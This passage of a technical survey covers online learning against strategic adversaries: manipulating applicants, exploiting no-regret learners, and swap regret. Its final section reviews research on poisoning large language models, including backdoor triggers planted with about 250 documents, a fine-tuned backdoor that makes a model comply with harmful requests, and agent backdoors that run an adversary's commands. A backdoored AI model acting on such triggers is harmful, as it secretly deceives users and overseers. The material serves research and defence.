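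The adversary behind this bound watches how likely the learner is to approve people without a certificate. If the probability is at least of order 1/√T, the adversary sends unreliable applicants who reveal nothing, and they cause order √T mistakes over T/2 such rounds. If the probability is lower, the adversary sends the applicants who lack the secret certificate. The learner then rarely sees their true features, and it is wrong with constant probability in each of roughly the first √T of these rounds.

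Randomizing makes a bigger difference in the agnostic case. If the best rule makes k mistakes, Ahmadi and colleagues' deterministic learner makes a number of mistakes of order

D · (k + L_G(log T + log D′)),

where D′ is the largest number of arrows that point to any one set of features. The logarithm of D′ appears because the learner has to allow for every starting point that a wrongly approved applicant might have had. On some problems, no deterministic learner can avoid the factor D in front of k. If D = 10 and the best rule is wrong about 2% of applicants, the learner may be wrong about 20%.

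Over T rounds, Hutton and colleagues' randomized learner makes on the order of √(T ln N) more mistakes than the best of N rules, which is the same rate as without manipulation. The previous best bound that depended only logarithmically on N grew as T^(3/4), because the learner behind it relied entirely on occasional rounds of approving everyone to see true features. The new learner also learns from its refusals, since an applicant it refuses has no better features to present.

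The class of rules usually doesn't include approving everyone. Without that option, the learner's regret must contain an extra term of order N when T is below about N²/log N. Ignoring constants, this raises the regret from about 830 to 1,830 for N = 1,000 and T = 100,000.

The learner must also let each applicant see the rule it has drawn. Hutton and colleagues cite an earlier result that the learner can suffer linear regret when applicants know only the probability of drawing each rule and respond to that.

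### A patient opponent

Unlike an applicant who applies for a loan once, a supplier who negotiates with the same program every week has reason to care what the program learns from her. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked what such an opponent can gain by playing the same game against the learner for T rounds, if each side's payoff in a round depends only on the two actions taken in that round.

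The natural benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*. This is the highest average payoff the opponent can secure by announcing a strategy, possibly a random one, and committing to it before the learner picks its best response. Under mild conditions on the game, an opponent facing a learner with sublinear regret can get arbitrarily close to this value by playing the same strategy in every round until the learner has found its best response.

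An opponent that changes its behaviour over time can sometimes do better. In the game below, each cell gives the opponent's payoff and then the learner's. Deng and colleagues use a very small number where the table has 0.1.

| Opponent | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but a learner that expects Bottom will prefer Middle. If the opponent commits to playing Top with probability below ½, the learner plays Middle and the opponent gets −2. If the probability is between ½ and about 0.91, the learner plays Right and the opponent's average payoff is at most 2 · ½ − 2 · ½ = 0. If it is higher, the learner plays Left, which also gives the opponent 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

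Now suppose the learner always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. Over 1,000 rounds, the opponent can exploit it as follows:

- The opponent plays Top for 500 rounds, and the learner settles on Left. By the end, Left has a total of 50, Right has 0 and Middle has −500.
- The opponent switches to Bottom. Left loses 1 per round, so after 50 rounds its lead over Right is gone.
- For the remaining 450 rounds, the learner plays Right. Middle would now earn 1 per round, but it needs all that time to make up its deficit.

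The opponent earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, for a total of 900. The learner earns 0. Its regret is also 0, because neither Middle nor Right would have earned more over the whole game, and Left would have earned −450.

Hedge and Exp3 can be exploited in the same way. They are *mean-based*, which means they rarely play an action whose total payoff is well below that of the best action. They switch more gradually than the learner in the example, but this makes little difference over a long game. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) traces this line of research to a 2018 study of auctions by Braverman and colleagues. They showed that a seller facing a buyer who uses a mean-based bidding algorithm can take the entire surplus, which is more than the seller's Stackelberg value.

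Deng and colleagues also identified games in which low regret is enough protection. These include games where the two payoffs always add up to the same amount, so the opponent can gain only what the learner loses, and any game where the learner has just two actions.

### Swap regret

In the example, the learner would have earned 450 more by playing Middle in the rounds where it played Right, because the opponent was playing Bottom in all of them. Ordinary regret doesn't measure this loss, because it compares the learner's total only with what it would have earned by playing Middle in all 1,000 rounds.

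*Swap regret* compares the learner with every way of consistently replacing its actions. Let rₜ(a) be the payoff that action a would have brought in round t, and aₜ the action the learner played. The swap regret is

max over π of Σₜ (rₜ(π(aₜ)) − rₜ(aₜ)),

where π assigns a replacement, possibly the same action, to each action. Ordinary regret allows only replacements that turn every action into the same one, so it is never larger. In the example, the best π replaces Right with Middle and leaves Left alone, and the swap regret is 450.

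If a learner's swap regret is sublinear, no opponent can earn more per round than the Stackelberg value plus an amount that vanishes as T grows. In the rounds where the learner played any given action b, the opponent played some mixture of its own actions. If b is a best response to that mixture, the opponent could have earned the same average payoff by committing to the mixture, so the average can't exceed the Stackelberg value. If b isn't a best response, each such round adds to the swap regret, so there can't be many of them.

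A standard construction by Blum and Mansour combines low-regret learners into one with low swap regret. It runs k copies of an algorithm such as Hedge, one for each of the k actions, and each copy outputs a probability distribution over all k actions. The learner then draws its action from a distribution α, chosen so that picking copy a with probability α(a) and sampling from that copy's distribution gives the same distribution α over actions. Copy a receives the payoffs scaled by α(a), so its regret measures how much the learner could have gained by replacing action a with another. The k regrets add up to the swap regret, which is at most of order √(kT log k).

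The trick in the example fails against this learner. Once the learner starts playing Right, the copy for Right gets data only from rounds when the opponent plays Bottom. The 500 rounds of Top don't count against Middle, so the copy soon recommends Middle and the opponent gets −2. Over a million rounds of this game, the learner's swap regret is at most about 7,300, but the trick would require 450,000.

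Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, proved that low swap regret is also necessary. Suppose an algorithm has swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, so it would have gained R by replacing each action a with some action π(a). They construct a game in which the learner's possible payoffs come from that sequence, and the opponent's payoff in each round is half of what the learner would gain by switching from a to π(a). An opponent that reproduces the sequence earns R/2. If it instead commits to a fixed strategy, the learner plays a best response and cannot gain by switching, so the opponent earns at most 0. By reproducing the sequence, the opponent therefore earns at least R/2 more than its Stackelberg value.

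For any algorithm with linear swap regret, there is a game in which an opponent can exploit it by a linear amount. That game depends on the algorithm, so the algorithm may still be safe in the game it plays.

### How fast the protection arrives

Swap regret that vanishes in the long run can still leave a learner exposed for a long time. Hartline shows that the opponent's average payoff exceeds the Stackelberg value by at most Cr, where r is the learner's swap regret per round and C depends on the game. C can be arbitrarily large, as in this example, where the opponent's payoff again comes first:

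| Opponent | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 0, 0.01 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The opponent wants the learner to play Left, but Right is better for the learner whenever the opponent might play Up. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0. But the learner loses only 0.01 by playing Left against Up. If the learner's swap regret is 0.005 per round, the opponent can earn 0.5 per round, so C is 100. For a learner tuned to payoffs between 0 and 1, the usual bound on swap regret falls to 0.005 per round after about 220,000 rounds. Limiting the opponent to 0.05 per round takes about 22 million rounds.

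### Private information, budgets and several learners

In many repeated games, the learner knows something the opponent doesn't. For example, a buyer knows how much it values today's item, but the seller has to guess. In these *Bayesian games*, the learner chooses a plan that assigns an action to each possible situation. The Stackelberg value is defined by assuming that the opponent commits to a single strategy against the whole plan.

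Mansour and colleagues showed that an opponent can still exploit a learner that runs a separate low-swap-regret algorithm for each situation, by an amount that grows linearly with the number of rounds. In an auction where the buyer is the learner and the seller is the opponent, the buyer may bid high for a valuable item in some rounds and for a less valuable one in others. Each bid can be a best response to the seller's behaviour in the rounds where it is made, even though no single seller strategy would make the buyer's whole plan a best response.

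It is also unclear what swapping a plan should mean. Suppose a buyer accepts an offer half the time in each of two situations. The buyer could be mixing "always accept" with "never accept", or "accept only in the first situation" with "accept only in the second". Both mixtures produce the same behaviour, but replacing their components can produce different results. Mansour and colleagues proposed one version of swap regret that is sufficient for protection and a weaker one that is necessary.

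*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version that is both, called *profile swap regret*. It is calculated from the average joint behaviour of the two players over all rounds. This average can be split into parts that each pair one strategy of the learner with one of the opponent, and each split has a total, which is what the learner would gain by best responding in every part. Profile swap regret is the smallest total over all possible splits. A learner is safe from exploitation exactly when its profile swap regret is sublinear, including in games with several moves per round, such as poker.

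Computing the profile swap regret of a finished game is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast way to do it in general. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues nevertheless give an efficient learner that keeps this regret to order √T. An auditor might therefore be unable to work out a learner's profile swap regret from the record of play, even if the learner's algorithm provably keeps it low.

Two papers from 2026 describe settings in which the standard theory no longer protects the learner:

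- *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) considers players with a limited budget for all rounds together. No learner can then guarantee sublinear regret against every sequence of moves, let alone low swap regret, because it can't know whether to spend now or save. It can still guarantee low regret against an opponent whose behaviour stays the same.
- *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) shows that an opponent can exploit several learners jointly even if each has low swap regret. In its example, two learners each try to match the opponent's choice of 0 or 1, and the opponent wants them to disagree. If both use Blum and Mansour's method, the opponent can alternate between 0 and 1, which keeps both learners close to tossing separate coins.

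### What the learner has to know about the other side

The guarantees for applicants and for a patient opponent rest on different knowledge.

| | Strategic classification | Repeated game |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the data | Many applicants, each acting once | One opponent in every round |
| What they know | The rule in force | Possibly the learner's whole algorithm |
| What they want | Approval | The highest total payoff for themselves |
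| What the learner must know | Which changes applicants can make | Its own payoffs |

In strategic classification, a mistake about what applicants can do may lead the learner to reject a correct rule. Suppose the lender with the three savings bands has correctly settled on requiring high savings, but one applicant with low savings has generous relatives and can jump two bands. She shows high savings and defaults. According to the lender's graph, only people with middle or high savings could have shown high savings. Because the correct rule approves both groups, the lender takes her default as evidence against the rule and discards it.

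Ahmadi and colleagues give a bound for a lender that doesn't know the graph but has a list of candidates that includes the right one. This bound grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but D must count every change that any of the candidate graphs allows. Hutton and colleagues cite a result that, without knowledge of the manipulation structure, the number of mistakes may have to grow in proportion to the number of rules.

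A mistake about what applicants want can do just as much harm. A competitor could send an applicant with middle savings who hides part of her money so that her savings look low. The lender refuses her and then finds out that she would have repaid. It concludes that the right rule must approve people with low savings, which again rules out the correct rule. Even pointless changes can matter. Hutton and colleagues assume that applicants present their true features whenever these are good enough, so approving everyone reveals those features. In Ahmadi and colleagues' model, applicants may change their features needlessly, so approving everyone would reveal much less.

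In both papers, the learner also sees the true label in every round. A lender doesn't find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so the bounds fit best where the outcome becomes known whatever the learner decides.

The guarantee from low swap regret is less fragile because it holds whatever the opponent wants. If the opponent only wants the learner to lose, the game is zero-sum, and even low ordinary regret limits the opponent to its Stackelberg value. But limiting the opponent's payoff doesn't ensure that the learner does as well as it could.

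A learner with some idea of the opponent's aims can try to do better. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025), in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, study a learner that has a list of the opponent's possible payoffs and the probability of each. The opponent knows the learner's algorithm and responds in its own best interest. They show how to compute, in polynomial time, the low-regret algorithm that earns the learner the most on average. In effect, the learner offers each type of opponent a pattern of play that suits both sides, and switches to a low-swap-regret method if the opponent departs from it. If the list is wrong, the learner may lose the extra gains, but its regret stays low.

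## Do these results apply to the poisoning of large language models?

A large language model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in billions of documents, many of them from websites that anyone can edit. An adversary can therefore corrupt the training sample by publishing text. The usual aim is a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain phrase, the *trigger*. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests don't reveal the change.

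Earlier experiments gave the adversary a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that share at all, or only on the number of planted documents.

### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, which came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions in the training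 data. They repeated each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this on 300 test prompts by comparing the perplexity of the text each model generated with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and an increase above 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 planted documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so a 22-fold drop in their share made no clear difference.

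In a second experiment, the researchers kept the model fixed and varied the share of planted examples. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. Across shares from 0.1% to 5%, the backdoor's success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had been trained on. Control prompts, which had either no trigger or a phrase similar to it, rarely caused a switch.

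The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The backdoor made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. According to a formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to these runs, increasing the total number of training examples from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the number of planted examples needed for 80% success only from about 30 to 34. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a similar threshold of about 50 examples for Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters trained on 1,000 to 10,000 examples, even though the planted answers contained nothing harmful.

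### Why more clean data doesn't help

Suppose the trigger occurs in one genuine document in a trillion, and the training set holds 100 million genuine documents. The expected number of genuine documents with the trigger is 0.0001, so there are almost certainly none. The 250 planted documents are then the only evidence about what should follow the trigger. Even if the model fails on all documents that contain the trigger, its average error on genuine documents rises by at most one in a trillion. The training set would need 250 trillion genuine documents, on average, to include 250 with the trigger, and no number would be enough if the trigger never occurs in genuine text.

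Guarantees on average error therefore don't rule out the attack. The theorem that targeted error can go to zero as the corrupted share vanishes doesn't rule it out either, because it assumes the target is drawn at random from the genuine distribution. But once the model is in use, the adversary can put the trigger in every prompt it sends.

Manoj and Blum (2021) proved in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* that a backdoor attack can succeed with enough planted examples, however small their share of the training data. Suppose the class contains a rule that labels all genuine messages correctly and gives every message with the trigger the adversary's label. ERM then fits all the training data, including every planted example. If the planted examples are independent draws, the usual PAC bound applies to them as if the adversary's labels were true. Up to a logarithmic factor, (d + log(1/δ))/ε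 planted examples are enough to make ERM give the adversary's label to all but a share ε of new messages with the trigger. This bound doesn't depend on the number of clean examples.

The attack requires a class of rules that can label genuine inputs correctly while giving inputs with the trigger the label the adversary wants. Manoj and Blum measure this ability by *memorization capacity*, the number of separate sets of unusual inputs that the class can label in every possible way while still labelling genuine inputs correctly. Linear rules on 1,000 features have some memorization capacity if genuine messages use only 100 of those features, because the adversary can put its trigger in an unused one. Thresholds on a suspicion score have no memorization capacity if genuine scores fill the whole range, so the attack is impossible.

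This explains why clean data doesn't dilute the attack, but not why 250 documents are enough. If d grows with the number of parameters, so does the number of planted examples in the theorem, but Souly and colleagues needed no more for a model with 13 billion parameters than for one with 600 million. The two results are compatible because the theorem gives a sufficient number of examples, and fewer may be enough.

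### What the bounds give at this scale

For many standard kinds of neural network, the VC dimension d is at least of the order of the number of parameters. If d is 13 billion and η is 0.00016%, the bound of order dη on targeted error is about 21,000, even before multiplying by its constant of 42. The bound is therefore vacuous, since an error rate can't exceed 1.

The result is the same at every model size. A model with d parameters trains on 20d tokens, so if b of them are planted, then η = b/(20d) and dη = b/20. Here b is about 420,000, so dη is about 21,000. It would fall below 1 only if the adversary planted fewer than 20 tokens in the entire training set. The theorem about a vanishing share assumes that the class stays fixed while the sample grows. When the class grows in proportion to the sample, a smaller share no longer improves the bound.

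VC theory is of little use for these models even without an adversary. If genuine documents average 1,680 tokens, as the planted ones did, the largest training set holds about 155 million documents. The clean error rate of order d/n is then about 84, although such models plainly do learn.

Exact ERM is also a poor description of how these models train. ERM gives the same result regardless of the order of the examples, but Souly and colleagues found that their order and concentration mattered. When a training step contained many planted examples, more of them were needed in total, perhaps because the attack takes a certain number of separate updates to succeed. In fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, lowering the learning rate (the size of each update) by a factor of 16 raised the number of planted examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

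Continued training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor in Pythia. In Llama, 100,000 further clean examples removed it almost completely. Clean data without the trigger gives no evidence against the backdoor, but training on it can still overwrite what the model has learned. The speed of this loss varied with how the planted examples had been mixed in, and the researchers had too few cases to explain the differences.

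Two other assumptions are doubtful. Web pages contain text copied from one another, so genuine documents aren't independent examples, and these experiments don't test how much that matters. Most text also has many acceptable continuations, so there is no single correct label to learn. The agnostic rate of √(dη) would fit better, but it comes to about 145, which is no more useful.

Analyses that assume far more examples than features can miss important effects even in linear models. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) studied linear classifiers in which the numbers of examples and features grow together. They proved that strengthening the trigger in the planted examples eventually makes the attack less effective if the trigger at test time stays the same. Accuracy on clean data also rises, because of a noise term that disappears when examples far outnumber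 features.

### Other behaviours and larger models

Souly and colleagues warned that more complex behaviours might need more planted data, and noted that they hadn't tested whether their backdoors survive realistic training after the first stage. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, examined both questions. Their backdoor makes an agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, run a command of the adversary's choice. They planted it only in the first stage of training and measured it after three further stages on clean data.

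The attack worked well on the largest model when it poisoned about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of a training set of 100 billion tokens. The table gives the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

| Parameters | Trigger that occurs naturally in requests | Rare phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
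| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The models of all three sizes were trained on the same amount of data, so the number and share of planted documents did not vary between them. The increase therefore comes from the size of the model.

With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never succeeded in any of the five settings that Hu and colleagues tried. With 50,000 and the rare phrase, it succeeded on 0.6% of prompts for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The larger models had more training data, so the poisoned share of that data fell from 0.07% to 0.01%. Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share explains this pattern, but each figure comes from a single run. In the main experiment, success rates across repeated runs of the largest model with the rare phrase ranged from 3.8% to 20%.

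So the figure of 250 doesn't apply to this behaviour. The results don't show whether the number required for it would stay constant as training sets grow. They also don't separate the difficulty of the behaviour from the effect of the later training stages.

The share of planted text may matter more when genuine text covers the same subject. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes attempts to shift a model's preference between two entities, without a trigger. In a model with 65 million parameters, planting 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference for the adversary's choice by 18.6 percentage points, and planting 0.001% raised it by 3 points. The effect of a given share was roughly stable across model sizes. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, but models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.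 Larger models were therefore less affected after fine-tuning, unlike in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

Average damage also depends on the share of training data that is corrupted. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models with different shares of corrupted data and measured their perplexity on clean text, but didn't measure backdoors. The relative increase in perplexity followed a power law in the corrupted share, with an exponent that varied with model size and training time.

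Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a partial explanation of why the share of poisoned data matters so little for backdoors. In their model, the adversary adds a trigger of adjustable strength to a share η of one class and flips the labels. To reach a given success rate, the trigger's strength must grow as η^(−1/2) against a linear classifier, but only as η^(−1/4) against a simple neuron that can adapt to the trigger. If the share falls 22-fold, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the trigger must be 4.7 times as strong for the linear classifier and 2.2 times as strong for the neuron. Accuracy on clean data barely changes in either case. However, the required strength still depends on the share, so the theory doesn't predict that a constant number of poisoned samples is enough, and a trigger phrase in a text has no obvious equivalent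 of strength.

None of these follow-up studies trains a language model with more than 13 billion parameters from scratch. Hu and colleagues expect models in commercial use to be at least as vulnerable as their own, but they couldn't afford to test this.

### Is worst-case theory too pessimistic?

The theory is too pessimistic as a forecast of how often attacks succeed. The dη bound gives no guarantee against 20 planted tokens, yet 100 whole documents weren't enough to make a model write gibberish, and 250 weren't enough to take over an agent. The theorems assume an adversary who can inspect the entire sample and replace any part of it, whereas someone who publishes web pages can only add text and usually doesn't know the rest of the data or the training method.

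The indistinguishability argument behind the impossibility proofs is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on d, ERM or independent examples. Suppose an obscure but genuine archive contains 250 documents in which a certain phrase precedes a string of random characters. An adversary could plant the same documents. Any method that uses only the text must treat both cases alike, and adding documents without the phrase doesn't help tell them apart.

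A developer can avoid this only by using other information, such as where the documents came from or which behaviours are never wanted. Souly and colleagues tried the second approach on their language-switching backdoors by training the models to answer German questions in English, using examples that did not contain the trigger. With 100 such examples, the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo fell below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia. Such training works less well for an action that is sometimes legitimate, such as running a downloaded program. For agents, Hu and colleagues suggest checking commands before they run.

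A developer could also remove the capacity that the attack exploits by making the model ignore every small group of documents, but the model would then lose names and facts that it needs to learn from only a few documents. Manoj and Blum proved that, under certain assumptions, learning a rule that resists backdoors is nearly equivalent to finding and deleting the planted examples.
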